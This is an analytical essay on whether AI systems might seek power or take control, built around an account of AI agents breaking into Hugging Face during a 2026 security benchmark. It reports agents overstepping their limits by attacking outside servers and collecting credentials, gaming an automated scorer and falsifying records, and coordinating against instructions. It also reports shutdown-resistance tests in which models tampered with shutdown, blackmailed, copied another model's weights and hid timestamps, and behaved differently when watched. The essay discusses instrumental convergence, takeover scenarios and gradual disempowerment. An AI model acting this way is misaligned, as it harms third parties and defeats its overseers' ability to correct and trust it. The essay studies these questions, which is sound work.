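METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, from various sources, in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and tried to deceive someone. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list shows that such behaviour happens in ordinary use as well as in experiments, but not how often, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

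### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case began in a security test. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof of success. The instructions clearly prohibited any other method. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

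Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate from ExploitGym that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared system. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. They assigned one another parts of the work. Of the tasks they discussed during the incident, 93 per cent were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

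About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Later, agents gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

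METR, working with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, read the agents' reasoning. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the flags from public information, but they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. Earlier reports had supposed that the agents were looking for the answers, and Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that they might not even have thought of this as cheating.

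Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI system classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had found the flag, and they could apparently have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

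The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to his data, another objected on ethical grounds. A third noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on when a fellow agent sent "GO". METR found that, of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some time before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part in the attack. Most of them resemble the knowing wrongdoer in the electoral office, although their misgivings may only be phrases they learned to write in training.

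The written instructions ruled out what the agents did, so they explain little of it. OpenAI's explanation focuses on training. The company found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training then reinforced them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. So the scoring left out something important, how the agent got its result, and this omission affected the agents' behavior more than the written instructions about it.

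But some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, which an agent maximising only its own score would not do. OpenAI believes that this unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which it had taught agents to work in teams. If so, the agents had acquired a tendency to help one another that nobody had specified and that would have been hard to predict from any list of their goals. They also collected passwords and administrator rights without a definite plan for using them, perhaps because such things are useful for almost any goal. The tendency to seek things that serve many different goals is known as instrumental convergence.

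METR's inquiry had serious limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for much of the reading, and couldn't rule out that the copies had misled them. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

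### Whether better engineering is enough

One could reply that these are ordinary engineering faults. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks with no acceptable way to give up, rewarded cheating in training, and ran the test without its usual safeguards. On this view, engineers can fix all three without a theory of amoral machines, much as they learned to stop boilers from exploding.

OpenAI's findings support much of this reply. When it retested the models with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also found that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. OpenAI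 is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for, and it admits that future incidents may not resemble this one. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when there are so many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 50 would break into another system under the original conditions, and one in 5,000 under the improved ones. A launch of 50,000 agents would still include ten that would do it, and in July a single agent's message started the message board that hundreds of others joined.

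These machines are also harder to test than boilers, because they can behave better while they are being tested. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models cheat much less, METR will have to ask whether they have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. The July agents had already tried to falsify their own records. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained false entries, though all the false entries it found were small trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

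Oversight can also fail when people don't act on warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how important this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signals. OpenAI's own alarm didn't lead to an investigation until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on somebody checking the results and correcting the goal in time, which did not happen here. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to establish whether training caused such behaviour and whether a company's planned fixes would address the cause.

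So the reply is probably right about each fault once somebody has found it, but engineers may not find the next one before it does serious damage. The second premise of the argument requires only that following a specification is not a reliable safeguard, and the incident supports that quite strongly. The incident is much weaker evidence that machines would try to rule anyone, since these agents were trying to pass a test.

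One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That may be too pessimistic, since smaller failures will presumably continue. But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still change the machine afterwards. Wiener's factory owner could go bankrupt and then start another business with a better program. A government that had given a similarly flawed machine control of its police might fully understand the fault and still be unable to correct it.

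## Whether such machines would seek power and could take it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected passwords they had no definite plan for using. Much of the fear that machines will rule for themselves comes from the idea that the agents did this because machines with almost any goal will try to gain power. But a takeover would require machines with no moral constraints both to seek power over people and to get enough of it to stop people from correcting them. People might also hand control to machines that never sought it, but that would be delegation rather than a takeover.

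### Why many goals give a reason to seek power

Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would have "basic drives" to understand and improve their own workings, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm and acquire resources. The argument doesn't require them to feel anything like hunger or fear. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would calculate no more digits if somebody shut it down, probably fewer if somebody changed its goal to counting sand, and more if it had more computers. So the machine has a reason to prevent the shutdown, guard its goal and take over other computers, and perhaps to get rid of anyone who might interfere, even though it would value none of these things for their own sake.

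In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, which implies that we can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goal from its intelligence. Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict some of what the machine will do even if we don't know that goal.

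Both arguments are about agents in a fairly demanding sense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes them, very roughly, as AI systems with goals and beliefs about the world that "behave in whatever ways they believe will best achieve their goals". A language model running in a loop with tools may fit this description during some tasks but not others.

### A theorem about shutdown

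*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to support such examples with a proof. It describes the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A goal gives each state a numerical reward, and an ideal agent chooses the actions that collect the most reward over time. A state's power is roughly how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with many goals, while a person in handcuffs has little power. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

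Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Nobody knows its goal, so each of the four outcomes gets a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Staying on is the better choice unless shutdown is the best outcome, so it is better with probability 3/4. If staying on let the machine choose among 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

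Staying on also gives the machine more power. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4. (This matches the earlier probability only because the values are evenly spread.)

The theorem holds even if the values aren't independent and random. It covers every way of reassigning any goal's values to the outcomes. For example, a machine might value shutdown at 4 and the other outcomes at 3, 2 and 1. These four numbers can be assigned in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, the machine would do better to stay on. Turner and colleagues prove that most assignments also favour staying on in much larger environments, at least for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of scoring the game would favour avoiding the ghosts,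 because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes and a dead player can reach only one.

So "most goals" means most of these reassignments, counted equally. But developers don't choose goals at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good one. Suppose developers make nine machines in ten prefer shutdown when asked to shut down, and the tenth gets its values at random, as in the small example. Then 7.5 per cent of the machines would do better to stay on, instead of 75 per cent. That would still be alarming with thousands of machines, but the figure depends much more on the developers' skill than on the theorem.

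The original result is also limited to ideal agents that can observe everything relevant. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends it to less perfect decision-makers, including some that learn from experience. But an agent doesn't always do better by seeking more power. In a counterexample from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The second action is twice as likely to be the best, because going through the more powerful state can be a detour.

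The theorem doesn't include people, which is a more serious gap for the question of who runs society. Turner and colleagues conjecture that ideal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power would disempower anyone else.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that the fear of machines seeking power confuses intelligence with motivation. The two come together in humans, he says, because natural selection is competitive and produced a primate that uses its reasoning to dominate rivals and amass resources. Engineers could build an intelligent system without such goals, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

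The objection that machines would have no ambition to dominate is a good answer to Turing, who concluded that machines able to out-think people would end up in control but gave them no motive. It doesn't answer Omohundro, because the machine that calculates pi needs no such ambition. It would take over computers to use them for its calculation.

Pinker also calls the worry about badly specified goals self-refuting. He says it assumes people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. It also assumes a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. The agents in July didn't fit that description of the machine, since many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and then took part in it. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because people do test their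 machines, but OpenAI's agents broke out during a test.

### Useful, sought and sought at any cost

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a more careful criticism by separating three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would go so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Each of the first two could be true without the next, and only the third would support the fear of a catastrophic takeover. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

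*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same point to self-preservation. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. A delivery robot might be trained both to deliver parcels and to stop when an engineer tells it to. Resisting the engineer would get more parcels delivered but defeat the other goal, so what the robot does depends on how much weight it gives each goal.

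However, Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank are moral, and a machine with no moral constraints would not have them. His example is therefore a better argument against the claim that AI in general would seize power than against the claim that amoral AI would. An amoral machine might still leave the bank alone because its goal is modest, because the robbery conflicts with another goal, or because it would take too much effort. A system that only has to translate a contract by noon would have no use for a factory it could seize only after that deadline. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reports recent philosophical work arguing that convergent drives may be more limited in timing and dominance than the standard accounts suggest. According to the paper, such criticisms change what the evidence has to show but leave the safety concern in place.

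Thorstad also doubts that developers will build machines that care so little about people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living human to test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do with real tools and a goal it had trouble reaching, because a model can give the right moral reasons and then act against them. Still, Thorstad is right that no known failure comes close to catastrophe. His examples include a simple program that learned to collect keys rather than open the chests they were for. The Hugging Face attack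 was far more serious, but the agents involved didn't try to disempower humanity either.

His best objection to the theorem uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large set of connected states that the machine can never leave, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the small example, with ten such states and three outcomes of staying on, entering Dreamland would be best with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If machines behaved as the count suggests, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by adding more of these states. If a sophisticated machine would instead see that all ten states are much the same, we can't infer what it prefers from the number of outcomes, and the original argument that it would avoid shutdown fails as well.

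The objection succeeds against the counting argument, because that argument's result depends on how finely somebody divides the outcomes. But it doesn't apply to the machine that calculates pi, which would get no digits in Dreamland however many states Dreamland contained, and so would still have a reason to stay out.

Thorstad also denies that a machine which accepts shutdown has merely been lucky in its values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could reassign his values so that he preferred the robbery, and if one added blackmail and murder as options, most reassignments would favour a crime. But given how people learn their values, this doesn't make it likely that he could easily have turned out that way. He expects a superintelligent machine with imperfect training to learn enough morality to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity. That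 may be true if its developers try to teach it morality, but it is little reassurance about a machine built to win wars whose developers make no such attempt.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a partly similar conclusion from decision theory. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his argument, randomly chosen desires would bias agents towards certain choices, including ones that leave more choices for later, but wouldn't guarantee them. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that disempowering humans might reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* replies by deriving the machine's incentive from premises about its persistence, without assuming any distribution of goals. But it concedes that no one can predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

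Taken as a whole, the theory seems to show that a machine has a reason to seek power if it pursues a large goal without limit and nothing else in its make-up opposes this. We can't tell from the theory how many real machines are like that.

### Tests of self-preservation

Experiments might help to check the theory, and the results of the 2025 tests of o3 and Claude fit it fairly well, since a shutdown would have kept both models from finishing their work. o3 tampered with its shutdown instructions in 7 per cent of runs. Claude tried blackmail, so it was also willing to harm a person to reach a goal, although the person and his company were fictional.

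In a study from April 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether models would protect other AI systems from shutdown. Toback summarises the results for seven leading models in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, a post on a Duke University website. In one scenario, a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server and delete all its files. The files included a smaller AI agent's weights, the numbers set during training that make up a model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights to another server and altered the timestamps to hide what it had done.

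Models in the study also inflated another agent's performance scores to keep it above the threshold for deletion, or changed a setting so that nobody could shut the agent down. Some appeared to comply while they were being observed and disobeyed afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, disabling the shutdown mechanism for "trusted" fellow agents in 99.7 per cent of trials.

Instrumental convergence doesn't quite predict this, because rescuing another agent did nothing to help Gemini 3 Pro clear a server. The researchers suggest that the models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty and survival from their training text, or may have treated deleting an AI system as a harm they were trained to avoid. If the second explanation is right, the resistance came from an attempt to give the models something like a moral constraint. So a machine might resist shutdown even if Omohundro's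 argument is wrong. Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, and a monitor that covers for the system it is watching is a problem whatever the cause.

One objection to all these tests is that the scenarios are contrived. In the blackmail test, the emails gave Claude a threat, a secret and somebody to use it against, as a thriller might, and a model trained on human writing may simply continue the story. Researchers also look for situations that bring out misbehaviour, so a rate of 7 or 99.7 per cent partly reflects how well they have searched and doesn't predict how often a model would do the same in an ordinary office.

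A standard set of tests is some improvement, because researchers can compare models on the same tasks. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* uses one called InstrumentalEval, which has six groups of tasks based on the classic convergent drives. Another model scores each response between 0 and 1, and the researchers calculate how often the score reaches 0.5. But a high rate doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal or that the behaviour would persist elsewhere. Researchers could establish either only by examining the model's internal workings.

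The objection that the tests are contrived offers only limited reassurance, because agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone scripting it, and some of the incidents on METR's list happened in ordinary use. The contrived tests show that models can resist shutdown and threaten people without anyone telling them to, but not that models have a lasting wish to survive, let alone to govern.

### What a takeover would have to achieve

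Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if machines sought and gained a great deal of power, people would not necessarily lose theirs. Instrumental convergence concerns "power to", the ability to achieve things, but people tend to fear "power over", the ability to get others to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. One person can gain "power to" without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while her patients get healthier. Even "power over" people needn't disempower them, as when a good basketball coach directs a team with its consent and for its benefit.

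Bales then distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. They can occur together, but they need different conditions.

| Kind of disempowerment | What people lose | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | Machines benefit from human labour or fear human interference, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good daily life | Machines keep taking the resources people need |
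| Disenfranchisement | Influence over how civilisation develops | Machines have enormous goals and control most of the resources |

Of the three outcomes, disenfranchisement is the closest to machines deciding who runs society. It can happen without misery. Bales imagines machines that build a civilisation across the galaxy but leave people most of the Earth's resources. People would still run their own affairs but have no say in almost anything else. Disenfranchisement can also happen together with the other two outcomes, if machines take so much that nothing is left for people. Bales quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that "you are made out of atoms" that the AI can use for something else.

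Incapacitation and disenfranchisement both depend heavily on how large the machines' goals are. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs few resources, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might find a use for nearly everything, and even minor human interference would reduce its earnings. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such large goals. He also notes that many systems with small goals might together have the same effect, much as a plague of locusts can strip a field.

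Weak machines couldn't control people. Very strong ones might have little reason to, with nothing to gain from human labour and nothing to fear from human anger. Only machines in between would have both the ability and the motive to dominate people, and Bales isn't sure there will be any. But very strong machines could still take what people need to live, and if they didn't need human labour, they would have less reason to keep people alive.

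Machines that could benefit from human labour might prefer to pay for it rather than take it by force. Bales compares them to countries, which can get what another country produces by conquest or by trade. War is expensive even for the winner. People under attack would try to shut down the attacking system, would use any AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with rival machines. A machine that could get most of what it wanted by paying wages would therefore take a large risk if it attacked to get the rest.

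For the most radical kinds of disempowerment to happen, machines would have to be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, and probably more numerous. They would also need to cooperate with one another and have very large goals that people had failed to bring under control, and people would have to give them substantial power to begin with. People could lose power even if some of these conditions weren't met, and Bales agrees that the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

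Bales assumed that machines would seek and gain power, and examined what would follow. His paper therefore doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is. It does show that evidence that machines gather resources, even in large amounts, is far from enough to show that they will rule.

### How close present machines are

By 2026, some of the conditions looked more likely to be met. Evaluators found that the best models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and could carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. Machines also cooperated with each other in the Hugging Face attack, which philosophers had until then only assumed could happen, although those agents gained nothing from it.

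A takeover would also require work lasting much longer than hours. As a rough illustration, suppose a plan to seize a country had 20 steps that all had to succeed. If the machine completed each step half the time, the whole plan would work about once in a million attempts. At 90 per cent per step it would work 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, and a machine might be able to repeat some that failed, although failed coups tend to attract attention, which would make retrying harder. The calculation still suggests that machines could remain very bad at this for years and then become dangerous rather quickly, so their present weakness is a poor guide to how soon that could happen.

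Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the literature has few concrete accounts of how AI systems would get from their present capabilities to a catastrophic threat. This doesn't prove that no plan would work, since a plan can succeed without its victims knowing it in advance. But it makes any confident probability of a takeover hard to justify, because such an estimate assumes that someone knows what the steps are.

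The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. A system could plan a campaign better than any general and have no soldiers, while a mediocre system could do enormous damage if it controlled a country's electricity. Tests of long tasks and simulated attacks mostly measure what a system can do once it has access to the necessary tools. They provide much less evidence about whether it could get that access, or keep it when people tried to take it away.

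Pinker similarly writes that an AI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors, infrastructure and robots. His essay also describes AI systems as confined to narrow, well-defined problems. That is no longer true, but they still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. However, this cooperation is easy to get. Companies already give agents email accounts, passwords and server access because agents can do useful work with them, and nobody has to deceive or threaten the companies into it.

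## How control could pass to machines by delegation

To delegate is to let someone or something else make decisions you are entitled to make yourself, as a company does when it gives an agent a password. Ministers delegate to civil servants and patients to surgeons, and normally nobody worries that they have lost control. They lose it only if they can't take the decisions back. People therefore keep control of a machine if they can in practice understand its decisions, reverse them, and replace it with people or another machine. A legal right to do these things isn't enough, because people will nearly always have that right even when they can't use it.

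Suppose a benefits office uses a program to sort new claims by urgency. The office has delegated the sorting but kept control of it. An official who finds a claim in the wrong pile can open the file, see why the program put it there and move it. If the program breaks down, the office can take claims in order of arrival, and people will wait a few days longer.

A finance minister who accepted all 1,000 of a system's recommendations last year is harder to judge. His record alone doesn't show whether he is in control, because the advice may have been good. His staff could test him by adding 20 deliberately bad recommendations. If he catches 18 of them, he is in control and has a good adviser, but if he catches only two, the system is setting the budget. He could still recover control by hiring economists, if any are still available.

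Suppose a single system pays ten million pensions and balances the electricity grid, and the staff who used to do this left years ago. Engineers may know that the system is making mistakes, and parliament may have the right to switch it off, but nobody will do so if ten million people would then miss their pensions. In that case, people have lost control even though they understand the problem. The test therefore has to include how long it would take to replace the system and what would happen to people in the meantime. If the company that built the system can still change it, however, the government has lost control to the company rather than to the machine.

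*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) explains that it is difficult to have a person approve each decision when decisions come too fast or are too hard to understand. Its example of automation without enough oversight is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar fall in the American stock market within about 36 minutes. Nobody could have corrected the trades one by one, but regulators later made exchanges pause trading in shares whose prices moved too sharply. People can lose control of single decisions and still control the system that makes them, provided that they can survive the harm it does before they change it.

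### Gradual disempowerment

The case of the pensions and the grid could arise without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could drift into something like it as machines replace people in the economy, the state and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions such as firms and governments have served people partly because they needed people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence them without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

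Producers and consumers currently depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy things mainly because someone will pay for their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complicated work. If AI can do that work too, firms will have less reason to pay people, people will have less to spend, and producers will have less reason to make what consumers want.

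Each firm has good reasons to delegate decisions to AI. A competitor that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may decide faster and at lower cost, and a firm that insists on human approval could go out of business. People will also stop training for work that they expect machines to do soon, so society will lose the people who could replace the machines before the machines have fully arrived. Rising wages would not be evidence against this theory, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

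The argument about the state is similar. Governments that needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can give their citizens less attention. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending. If angry citizens halve both, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue. If people provide only 10 per cent and the rest comes from automated companies, it loses 5 per cent. Citizens have the same rights in both cases, but in the second the government has much less reason to listen to them. Automated armies and police would remove another reason, since rulers have also needed people to enforce their orders.

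Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. This limited the harm ideas could do, though only weakly, as many murderous ideologies have shown. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread even if it was bad for everyone who held it. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training text of later models, and models from other companies could then reproduce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and people spread it because they found it funny or alarming, so it is only a weak example of what the theory predicts.

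Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can work in either direction, so we can't count on the state to regulate the market or on public opinion to restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create a problem in another. If people lose their wages, the government could tax the automated companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on their taxes and might choose to stop paying them.

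Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its specification exactly. A purchasing system buys the cheapest parts, a tax system collects what is due, and a recommendation system shows people what they will watch. No machine in this account has to seek power or deceive anyone. The agents in July 2026 failed differently, by breaking their instructions. Better obedience would have stopped them, but it would do little against gradual disempowerment and might even speed it up, because institutions delegate more readily to obedient machines.

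In the milder of two possible results, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what happens. In the more extreme one, they can't afford land, energy or food because automated industries outbid them. The extreme result requires much stronger assumptions, since even a government that has stopped listening to its citizens might still keep them from starving. The milder result would be enough for machines to decide who runs society, and it would be harder to notice because the usual economic figures would look good.

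### How strong the account is

History supports the premise that dependence on their people makes rulers more responsive, but there are exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from oil since the 1970s, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to produce them. Pensioners are a less convincing exception. Governments spend heavily on them despite no longer needing their labour, but pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. No country has yet had to do without the labour of nearly all its people.

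One objection is that people would still own the machines and elect the government. If wages fell, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could tell the machines what to do. Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership is not enough to keep power in times of rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This comparison supports the theory only in part, because the aristocrats lost to other people. Owners who can't judge what their machines are doing have the same problem as the finance minister. If they can judge it, they keep control, but they may be a small group, in which case a few people rule by means of machines.

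Institutions might also adapt, as they did when factories replaced workshops. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because expensive rules give everyone a reason to evade them, and the countries that refuse to adopt them may become the richest. This is a serious concern, but rich countries have kept expensive restrictions on child labour and pollution for generations despite competition from countries without them. How long a restriction lasts depends on how much there is to gain by breaking it, and nobody knows how much that will be for AI.

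AI could also give citizens more power. If parliament published a 900-page bill with a clause that would take away tenants' right to appeal, few tenants would read it. An AI assistant loyal to a tenant could read the bill overnight, explain the clause to her and put her in touch with thousands of others it affects.

Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. These delegates would help people notice what is happening and organise against it, which the theory says they will otherwise fail to do. But they wouldn't restore the bargaining power that people lose when nobody needs their work. A tenant with an excellent delegate still needs somebody who has a reason to listen. She also has to be able to tell whether the delegate is loyal to her, which is a smaller version of the finance minister's problem.

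Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that institutions could lose the skills they need to take decisions back from machines. Each crisis draws analysts away from long-term work, officials rely more on machines, and eventually no one is left who could challenge the machines. In Sahoo's simulations, this becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. Those figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observations of any government, so they are no guide to when this might happen. The mechanism is plausible, and a government could check for it by having staff work without the machines for a week each year.

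### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given a machine a more impressive title than any other country has. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system with the face of a woman in traditional dress. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* quotes his promise that public tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use a government website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

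The argument for Diella was that software has no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that the avatar's speech to parliament emphasised this point. It is true of the software, but the people who write its specification and supply its data do have relatives and friends. Rama insisted that he was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions.

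A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation described in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The head of the public procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been finished. Meanwhile, prosecutors had accused AKSHI's managers of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, and AKSHI's director was under house arrest.

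24 Ore's *OCCRP* notes that no court has convicted anyone and that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. It also reports that Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur, was abducted in August 2025. His captors threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, and prosecutors suspect the same criminal group. Even a machine that compared bids perfectly would not have helped him, because intimidation can stop people from submitting bids for it to compare.

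Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, largely because it could not review decrees of this kind and the members had no standing to bring the case. But Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court also found that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. According to Radio Nacional's summary of the full reasons, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform, not an official. It called for human oversight of such systems and a way to suspend them if someone may have manipulated their data.

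In November, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work on procurement alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he said that losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand. If that is true, both systems should pass the reversal test quite easily. Albania could replace Diella immediately with little disruption. So far, Diella is a better example of people using a machine's reputation for impartiality than of a machine governing.

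### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler automated system and did far more damage. From 2016, the government used it to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared this with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they owed nothing.

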